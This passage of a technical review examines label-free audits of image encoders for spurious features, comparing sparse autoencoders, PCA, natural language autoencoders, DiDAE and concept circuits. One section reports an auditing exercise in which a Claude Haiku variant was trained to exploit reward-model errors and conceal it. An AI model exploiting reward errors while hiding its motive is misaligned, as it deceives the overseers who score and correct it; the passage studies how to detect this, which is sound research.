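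Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. That is fair, but the abstract's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. It relies on taking the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline comes close on all of them. Across models and layers, fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With five latents, the trained SAE in the table has a 15% error rate, compared with 20% for the best baseline.

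The baselines are also less random than they sound. Gemma's vectors have 2,304 entries, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Suppose $r$ is a latent's random starting direction and $f$ is a real feature perpendicular to it. The soft-frozen rule allows the direction

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

which has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature, about 30 times what chance would give. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting direction. That rules out an exact match, but a latent can still learn a good deal about the feature. The frozen decoder in the table has some help too. Its directions are random draws from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, and covariance is exactly what PCA uses.

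### What the random baselines imply for discovery

The SAE's encoder determines which inputs activate a latent most, and both decoder baselines have a trained encoder. Their scores show that latents can be readable even when their directions are partly or wholly random. The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for browsing, and it did much worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for ease of description, where guessing gives 0.5. Training therefore seems to matter for the part of the SAE that an auditor relies on most.

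The decoder matters more for other uses. Rao and colleagues named each latent after the word closest to its decoder direction, and DIAL removes the directions. If those directions were mostly random, the names would be unreliable and DIAL would remove the wrong things, even if the latents' top images looked sensible.

The team also briefly compared ready-made SAEs from four layers of CLIP ViT-B/32 with completely untrained ones, looking at images for latents that were active less than 0.1% of the time. Some trained latents in two of the layers showed clearer concepts, while many in the other two were ambiguous. The team gave no scores, and the untrained SAEs were a different baseline from the frozen ones, so this comparison provides little evidence about images either way.

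A random baseline would be particularly useful for Beattie and colleagues' result on DINOv3. A frozen-encoder SAE of the same size would show how many of the 87 classes their better SAE found could be chance matches.

### Different runs, different dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed that SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features when only the random starting point changes. Papadimitriou and colleagues found the same with SigLIP2, where the differences were mostly among rarely used latents. The problem is worse for unnamed features, because an auditor without labels can't check what a run has missed.

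Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer an optimistic explanation in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every embedding is a sum of a few features from a large fixed set, which they call atoms. They prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary too small for all the atoms will recover the ones most common in its training data. Two SAEs of different sizes would then differ mainly because the larger one also recovers less common atoms.

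The test used two text embedding models and SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew, apparently because they split into narrower ones, but came back when it grew further. This is good evidence that common features are not just accidents of training. But 70% of 4,000 is only 2,800 features, or about 2% of the largest dictionary, so the result isn't evidence about the other 98%.

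Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs on five different collections of text. Any two SAEs shared 26–59% of their features, while PCA directions from different collections usually had no matches, and at most 15% matched. This favours SAEs if an auditor wants one dictionary for many datasets. It matters less for Neuhaus and colleagues' PCA, which is meant to be specific to each class. The theory could apply to image embeddings, but the experiments covered only text.

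Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL, which replaces the SAE's encoder with a search, on image encoders. To measure how much the search helps by itself, they kept a standard SAE's dictionary and searched for the best activations for each input. On artificial data with 3,072 features, this raised the correlation with the true activations from 0.83 to 0.98. With 9,216 features, a TopK SAE had learned mostly wrong directions, and the same search left the correlation at 0.05. Because the search can't make up for a bad dictionary, Choi and colleagues run it throughout training. They also penalise pairs of similar directions that are active on the same input. On real vision and language models, ConSDL's activations were 35.9% more consistent between runs than the average for six kinds of SAE.

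ConSDL could give consistent results without separating a bird from its background. Its search includes an L1 penalty, which favoured merged latents in the earlier bird example, so every run might produce the same mixture of duck and lake.

In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) propose a fix that takes less compute. They force the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder vectors to equal 1. This reduced the share of dead latents from about 20% to nearly zero in SAEs with 4,096 latents, and made separate training runs more alike in larger SAEs. The constraint also generally made gender easier to remove from a classifier of professions, although standard training did slightly better on Gemma when few latents were active. All of these tests used language models.

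Brzozowski and Chung also dispute the stability of archetypal SAEs, an earlier proposal that builds dictionary directions from real embeddings. They argue that those SAEs agreed between runs because every run started from the same k-means clusters. If so, the agreement is weak evidence that the features are real.

### Why rare spurious features are the hard case

Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data roughly indicate how common a feature must be for an SAE to recover it. They combined 3,200 features in vectors of 100 entries. The most common features appeared in about 6% of inputs and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. Four types of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance, but the best, TopK, recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

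If an SAE recovered features strictly in order of frequency, recovering 43% of them would include features found in about 1 in 1,100 inputs, while recovering 8% would include only those found in at least about 1 in 35. Complete bird feeders may appear in only about 1 in 6,700 ImageNet images. These cut-offs come from one artificial setup and shouldn't be taken literally for CLIP, but they show how an SAE can reconstruct embeddings well and still miss a feature that matters a lot for one class. Missing a feature that appears in 1 in 6,700 images adds very little to the average reconstruction error, so training puts little pressure on the SAE to give it a latent. Beattie and colleagues' SAE had similar trouble with small parts of fish.

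A larger dictionary should help, but its rarely used latents are the least stable. If the SAE were trained only on hummingbird photographs, feeders would no longer be rare in its training data.

Narrowing the data creates a different problem if the feature nearly always accompanies the class. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day, coins one word for both, and needs separate words only after seeing a tree on its own. Their proof assumes that each feature sometimes appears without the other, unless one is a special case of the other. Feeders meet this condition well enough, but rails under freight cars barely meet it.

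The worst case is a feature that is rare in general but almost universal in one class, such as an annotation that one hospital prints on nearly all of its COVID-positive scans. A dictionary trained on a broad collection of images may have no latent for the annotation because it is too rare, while one trained on the positive scans may not separate it from the signs of disease. PCA and k-means have the same problem, so it isn't a reason to prefer them. Solving it requires images in which the annotation appears without the disease, and an auditor who doesn't suspect annotations won't know to look for such images.

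### How SAEs have done in audits of language models

Researchers who audit language models have tested SAEs on a task closer to discovery. In an exercise by Marks and colleagues, the task was to find out what was wrong with a model deliberately trained to have a hidden motive. A later version used a variant of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The model's training data included invented documents about 52 errors in the reward models that score chatbots' answers, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these errors and hide that it was doing so.

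SAEs helped in the earlier exercises, but Marks notes that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, also worked well on the model's training data. Bricken and colleagues later gave AI agents an SAE to audit with. The agents could succeed if the SAE had been trained on the same data as the model, but failed if the SAE's training data left out the invented documents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) takes this as a sign that the SAE may have been little more than a complicated way to search the training data.

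Image SAEs carry a similar risk. An SAE trained on web photographs may have no latent for a hospital's annotations. One trained on the hospital's scans may do little that an image search couldn't, since an auditor who has the training images can cluster them and look at them directly.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replace the dictionary with ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. One, the verbalizer $V$, turns an internal vector $h$ into a short description. The other, the reconstructor $R$, tries to recover the vector from the description alone. Training minimizes

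$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h))\rVert_2^2$$

This formula doesn't require the description to be readable, so the team first trains both copies on summaries written by Claude. It then uses reinforcement learning to improve the reconstruction. The finished NLAs explain 60–80% of the variance.

The team used NLAs to investigate why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating small cues in the question as signs that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. This was a spurious feature in a real model, and nobody had named it in advance.

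Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports results from the Haiku audit with NLAs and SAEs trained only on generic data. An AI agent won if it discovered that the model's odd habits exploited known errors in reward models. Without access to the training data, agents won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs didn't reliably help, with or without the training data. When the agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, search worked well by itself and NLAs added nothing.

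The NLA had an advantage in this comparison because it started as a copy of the audited model, which had already learned from the invented documents, while the SAE had to learn everything from generic text. This advantage is a legitimate strength of the method, but it means the result doesn't show that text is a better format than a dictionary.

The audit also rewarded finding the motive behind a model's habits, which is a more abstract task than finding spurious image features. The SAE revealed individual habits, for example through a latent for chocolate in recipes, but not the motive. NLAs were better at revealing the motive, but didn't significantly increase the number of habits that the agents found. Looking for feeders or rails in images is more like listing habits, so the benchmark is weaker evidence against SAEs for images than the win rates suggest.

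No one has yet shown that NLAs work on an image encoder, and the method would need changes. When an NLA is applied to a language model, a copy of that model can write the descriptions. CLIP's image encoder produces no text, so a separate language model would have to be trained to describe its embeddings. CLIP's text encoder might be a starting point for the reconstructor, since it already maps text into the same space.

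The main danger would be invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the text a model has read, although their general themes are more reliable than their specifics. One description named a historical source that the text never mentioned, though the text was about the same period. With images, a description of a duck's embedding might mention a lake because ducks are usually on lakes, whether or not the embedding encodes one. An auditor looking for spurious backgrounds would have trouble telling whether the encoder or the describer had associated the duck with a lake.

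## What an audit without labels still needs

An auditor can fit an SAE, PCA or k-means to an encoder's embeddings without labels. This produces a long list of latents, directions or clusters, most of them harmless. A latent for rails, for example, matters only if some classifier uses rails to predict the class "freight car".

The auditor has to specify a task to identify a fault from the list, and every way of doing that involves some supervision. Neuhaus and colleagues' PCA used class labels to pick out the freight car photographs. DIAL+ doesn't use those labels, but it needs the class names for its prompts. A trained classifier also specifies a task, but it was itself trained on labels. Even then, someone who knows what a freight car is has to decide that rails aren't part of one.

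### Why statistics can't settle what is spurious

In the earlier bird example, $o$ stood for the bird and $b$ for the background, each either 1 or −1. Suppose now that they match in every training photograph, and that a classifier answers "waterbird" when this score is positive:

$$s = w_o\,o + w_b\,b$$

Because $o = b$ in all the photographs, only the sum $w_o + w_b$ affects the score. A classifier with $w_o = 1$ and $w_b = 0$ uses only the bird, and one with $w_o = 0$ and $w_b = 1$ uses only the background. Both give every training image the same score, so no calculation on those images and labels can favour one over the other.

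Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, built a version of Waterbirds like this and fine-tuned DINOv2 on it. They then estimated a background direction from 128 images, showing 64 birds on both water and land, and penalised the classifier for relying on it. This raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the form of the penalty. The 128 images were enough to correct the classifier only because someone had already decided that it shouldn't rely on the background.

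When the correlation between a spurious feature and a real one is weaker, their statistics can differ, but the spurious feature may still be the better predictor. Suppose chest drains appear in 90% of a hospital's scans of collapsed lungs and in almost no others, while the edge of the collapsed lung is visible in only 70%. The drain then predicts a collapsed lung better than the edge does, although it is a treatment and not a sign of the disease. If the hospital instead wanted to find patients who had already received treatment, the drain would be the defining feature, even though the scans, their embeddings and any dictionary fitted to them would be the same.

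### Concept circuits

ConceptScope and the newer *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) both use frequency to sort features, but in opposite ways. ConceptScope flags a context concept if it is unusually strong within a class, while the newer paper flags features that rarely appear with the class but still influence the model.

They use a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Its sparse latents predict the outputs of a transformer's MLP blocks, which process each patch separately, in the same layer and later ones. The trained weights then show how strongly a latent $s$ feeds a later latent $t$:

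$$w_{s\to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l} d_s^{(l)},\ e_t \Big\rangle$$

Here $d_s^{(l)}$ is what $s$ writes to layer $l$, $e_t$ is the direction that activates $t$, and the sum covers the layers between $s$ and $t$. Chen and colleagues call the resulting network of latents a concept circuit.

One method finds the latent that most influences each class's score, then classifies the inputs to that latent. It labels an input "causal" if it has a high weight and is often active along with the latent, and "non-discriminative" if it is often active but has a low weight. An input with a high weight that is rarely active along with the latent counts as spurious. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, this last rule picked out graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds.

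Those are the only two classes they show, and Neuhaus and colleagues had already found both features. The rule would also misclassify some features. Rails run under nearly every freight car, so if the model relied on them, the rule would classify them as causal. A duck's webbed feet are usually under water, so a model that had correctly learned to use them could look as if it relied on something spurious.

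Chen and colleagues warn that interference between latents that rarely occur together can produce large weights, and their rule looks for spurious features among such latents. In a separate test on 50 ImageNet classes, they disabled the ten most important latents for each class. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22% when they ranked latents by weight multiplied by co-activation, but only to 48% when they used weight alone. An auditor therefore needs to test each latent the rule flags before concluding that the model relies on it.

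The discovery step needs images with class labels and a person to interpret the latents. The team took the labeled images from three datasets. They did not compare this step with PCA or clustering.

Their repair experiment on Waterbirds uses more supervision, because it sorts the training images by background. The team found the latents used to classify images with each background, water or land, then disabled those that appeared in only one set. With CLIP ViT-B/32, accuracy on waterbirds with land backgrounds rose from 48% to 71%. The same procedure with two kinds of SAE reached 53% and 56%. SpLiCE, which describes CLIP embeddings as sparse mixtures of named concepts and doesn't need an SAE, reached 60% after a person chose which concepts to remove.

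Accuracy on landbirds over land fell from 98% to 95%. The team doesn't report accuracy on landbirds over water, so it is unclear whether the classifier became better at recognising birds or just more likely to answer "waterbird".

### How DiDAE edits an image

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, test features by changing them. Their October 2026 method, the Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoder (DiDAE), adds an image generator to a frozen encoder. The generator learns to draw an image from its embedding, with a second code for details that the embedding leaves out, such as pose and layout. To test a direction $v_k$, DiDAE changes the embedding $z$ to

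$$z' = z + (c_k' - c_k)\,v_k$$

and draws the new image. Here $c_k$ is the image's current position along the direction, and $c_k'$ is the lowest or highest position found in a set of validation images. An auditor can then compare the two pictures, which is often more informative than a latent's top images.

The directions can come from any dictionary. Bender and colleagues use SAEs, SVD (which here amounts to PCA) and a supervised method called Procrustes alignment. If the rows of $Z$ are centred embeddings and the columns of $S$ are labels for known features, Procrustes alignment finds perpendicular directions $\Omega$ that minimize

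$$\lVert Z\Omega - S\rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Omega^{\top}\Omega = I$$

### Supervised, SVD and SAE dictionaries

The team compared the supervised and SVD dictionaries on Square, a set of synthetic images in which a small square appears on a plain background. The classifier has to judge the brightness of the square, but the brightness of the background predicts the answer in 98% of the training images. The score is how much of the classifier's error disappears after a repair, which I'll describe below in terms of average accuracy over the groups, $A$:

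$$\text{Gain} = 100 \times \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{1 - A_{\text{before}}}$$

The supervised dictionary gave a Gain of 79.2 and SVD gave 78.2. Repeated runs with the supervised dictionary varied by about two points, so the difference means little.

SVD found separate directions for the brightness of the square and of the background, but it mixed the square's horizontal and vertical positions, probably because those two vary equally and independently. The mixing didn't affect the Gain because position wasn't the shortcut. Square is also an easy test, since the team trained the encoder to output exactly these four properties, while a photograph's embedding has far more properties to separate.

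The SAE was tested on images with about four three-digit numbers each, drawn from 1,000 possibilities. The numbers sit in separate places in the image, but their representations must overlap in the embedding, which has only 512 entries. Switching off one SAE latent removed one number and left the others, which is consistent with the argument for overcomplete dictionaries. But the SAE had 1,000 latents with an average of four active per image, matching the data the team had built, and an auditor wouldn't know those figures. The team also kept only the examples in which only the chosen latent had switched off.

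The DiDAE paper doesn't run SVD on the numbers or an SAE on Square. On real images, it uses the supervised dictionary for faces and SAEs for tissue samples, animals and vehicles. It doesn't compare SVD with an SAE on photographs, though DiDAE would make that comparison easy.

### Ranking latents by what changes the decision

DiDAE can also search a dictionary for the latents that a particular classifier uses. It starts with a sparse regression. If $a_i$ holds image $i$'s positions along all the dictionary's directions, and $y_i$ is the classifier's score for one class minus its score for the other, DiDAE minimizes

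$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\beta^{\top}a_i + b - y_i\big)^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert_1$$

The penalty sets most entries of $\beta$ to zero, and the remaining latents become candidates. For each image, DiDAE moves each candidate as far as the validation data allow and uses the regression to predict whether the decision will flip. If so, it generates the edited image and runs the real classifier on it. A flip is verified only if the classifier's prediction changes and the encoder's output shows that the latent moved in the intended direction. The latents with the most verified flips rank highest.

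Bender and colleagues tried this on a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars using DINOv3 embeddings. They used the public SAE for CLIP, with 6,144 latents, as the dictionary. Browsing by activation returned a latent for trains, which doesn't help tell the two classes apart. Only four latents in the ranking had any verified flips. A latent named "bin" ranked first, followed by rail tracks (40 verified flips) and graffiti.

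The edited images also showed that some of the automatic names were inaccurate. The feature named "Bin" changed the body of the car, so it was legitimate. The feature named "Tracks" responded to a central view down a receding line, often with no car in sight, and the classifier classified these empty tracks as freight cars.

DiDAE describes the railway tracks shortcut as new. ConceptScope had already listed tracks as context for freight cars, but it hadn't shown that a classifier relied on them. DiDAE gives better evidence of this reliance, with two weaknesses. The classifier had only two possible answers, so it had to label an empty track as one kind of car or the other. The edits also often redrew the whole scene instead of just adding rails, and the verification step doesn't check that everything else stayed the same.

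The fireboat experiment shows why predicted flips need to be verified. A classifier trained on all the fireboat and lifeboat photographs was at least 99.6% accurate, so the team planted a shortcut by keeping only the training fireboats that activated the SAE's water-jet latent and the lifeboats that didn't. The regression then predicted 444 flips for the water jet and 309 for a latent named "hertfordshire". Running the real classifier on the edited images verified 92 of the water-jet flips but only 4 of the "hertfordshire" flips.

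The team acknowledges that finding the water jet was a check on the ranking, not a discovery. The dictionary was also certain to have a suitable latent, because the team had used that latent to plant the shortcut. They could have applied the same ranking to principal components, but they didn't try it.

### Repairing the classifier

To repair a classifier, DiDAE makes edited images that flip its decision. A judge, either a person or another model, decides whether each edit changed the class itself or only something spurious. If the edit was spurious, the image joins the training set with its original label, and the classifier trains further. These are the results for the latents that ranking found:

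| Task | Average group accuracy before | After | Gain | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic numbers | 74% | 87% | 48.7 | Classifier trained without the shortcut |
| Crocodile or lizard (NICO++) | 57% | 64% | 16.3 | Classifier trained without the shortcut |
| Freight or passenger car | 96.4% | 97.2% | 21.6 | First author |
| Fireboat or lifeboat | 95.5% | 98.1% | 58.4 | First author |

An auditor who already had a classifier without the shortcut wouldn't need the audit, so the last two rows are more realistic. The freight car result is too small to rely on. The classifier got only one of 28 freight cars with tracks wrong, and classifying that photograph correctly would raise the average by 0.9 points, more than the whole improvement. The fireboat result is clearer, because accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on images without a water jet and barely changed on the others.

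On NICO++, the repair beat four methods that need labels for the spurious feature. The best of those four had a Gain of 10.7, and Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining had a Gain of 0.

Bender and colleagues also compared this repair with projecting the spurious direction out of the embeddings and retraining a linear classifier. On Square, projection gave a Gain of 53.4 and training on edited images gave 84.7. On CelebA, the Gains were 22.6 and 70.6. Bender and colleagues suggest that encoders spread a feature over several redundant directions, so removing one leaves the rest. Yalavarthi and colleagues explained some of DIAL's results in a similar way.

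The judge can save time by giving one verdict per direction instead of one per image. On Square this worked as well as judging every image (80.1 against 79.2), but on CelebA the Gain fell from 32.7 to 20.9. CelebA's directions were less cleanly separated, so a single verdict could be wrong for many images.

### AI agents as judges

An AI model can do some of the judging. Fel and colleagues tested this on the chest-drain shortcut in X-rays. Each of their 1,152 training scans showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, or neither. They trained an SAE with 12,288 latents on the embeddings and kept the 120 latents that best separated the two classes.

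Claude Opus 5.5 then looked at the top five scans for each latent, with the active regions highlighted, and scored how spurious the latent seemed. One prompt explained the problem with drains. Another described only general kinds of spurious cues, such as medical devices, image borders and burned-in text. The first prompt yielded 24 latents for drains or tubes, and the second yielded 38 spurious latents, with 18 in common. The latents from the general prompt also included some for electrode leads and text markers.

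This is close to real discovery, since the general prompt never mentioned drains. But the distinction between spurious and genuine features came from medical knowledge in the prompts, which both listed real signs of a collapsed lung, such as a visible lung edge. The scans alone couldn't have supplied that distinction, because drains and disease always occurred together.

The team used the chosen latents to score another 600 scans, estimated a set of spurious directions from the highest and lowest scores, and penalised reliance on them. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Several versions of the penalty matched or beat the balanced result, but that result is only slightly better than guessing, which would give about 50%, and each test group had only 25 patients.

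The data also depended on drain labels. The 600 scans contained equal numbers with and without drains in each class, and the team tuned its settings on a validation set balanced in the same way. A hospital where nearly every patient with a collapsed lung has a drain couldn't assemble these sets without looking for drains first. The supervised baseline, a direction computed from drain labels, also closed most of the gap to balanced training. The team didn't test a baseline in which the agent judged principal components or clusters, although it could have looked at their top scans in the same way.

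### What "label-free" covers

The three approaches use different amounts of supervision, and none of them compares an SAE with PCA or k-means at discovery.

| Experiment | Labels for the spurious feature | Other supervision | Comparison without an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiDAE ranking on freight cars | None to find it; track groups to score the repair | Class labels and a person's verdicts | None |
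| Concept circuits, discovery | None | Class labels and a person to interpret latents | None |
| Concept circuits, repair | Background of the training images | Class labels | SpLiCE |
| Chest X-ray agents | Drain labels to balance and tune | Class labels and medical knowledge in the prompts | Direction from drain labels |

Other studies use "label-free" in a narrower sense. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) looks for the parts of CLIP that read text in images. One of its two scores requires no class labels but does require pasting text into images at known positions. This is sensible and takes little effort, but it only works for someone who already suspects that the model relies on text.

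In *EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026), the SAE learns from unlabeled images of prostate tissue. The method then selects which latents to remove using a classifier trained on scanner labels. Hospitals usually have scanner records, so these labels are easy to get, but they restrict the search to differences between scanners.

Researchers may also use labels to interpret the latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on embeddings of CT and MRI images. They used organ labels to measure whether each latent had a consistent meaning, and a vision-language model to describe it. Reconstruction error, which needs no labels, was a poor substitute for them. SAEs on an encoder with random weights explained up to 91.5% of the variance, more than any of their SAEs on DINOv3. Yet classifiers using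 the random encoder's latents had an AUROC of at most 0.651 at recognising anatomy, compared with 0.912 for DINOv3's original embeddings.

"Label-free" usually means that the dictionary was fitted without labels for the spurious feature. The audit may still have used class labels, prompts or human judgement.

### Why an empty result doesn't certify an encoder

An audit can miss a spurious feature because the dictionary has no latent for it, which is most likely when the feature is rare. DiDAE can also miss a feature if its generator can't draw it, or if changing the feature alone never flips a decision. In the freight car test, the classifier used DINOv3 and the dictionary came from CLIP, so a feature that only DINOv3 represents couldn't have appeared in the ranking.

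A layer may also encode a feature without a linear direction for it. Fel and colleagues trained DINOv2 while erasing the background at one layer with LEACE, a method that stops linear classifiers from detecting a concept. A new linear probe then detected the background with an AUROC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again. The training targeted the background, so this may be rare in ordinary encoders, but it shows that later layers can recover a feature that a linear method misses at an earlier layer.

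Even a perfect search would apply only to the tasks and classifiers that the auditor tried. The fireboat classifier was nearly perfect when it learned from all the photographs, but with the same encoder it relied on water jets after the team filtered its training data. An auditor could have found no harmful shortcut in the first classifier and still learned little about the second.

How much an empty result should reassure an auditor depends on how often the method finds faults that are really there. If the auditor starts with a probability $p$ that a classifier has a spurious feature, and the method finds such features with probability $d$ and raises no false alarms, the probability after an empty result is

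$$\frac{p\,(1-d)}{1 - p\,d}$$

Domino found the known slice in 36% of its test cases. If an auditor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model has a fault, and Domino finds nothing, the auditor should still put that chance at 39%. Lowering it to 5% would require a detection rate of about 95%. Auditors could estimate a method's detection rate by planting known faults, such as logos on trucks, and counting how many the method finds. The estimate would apply only to faults that resemble the planted ones.
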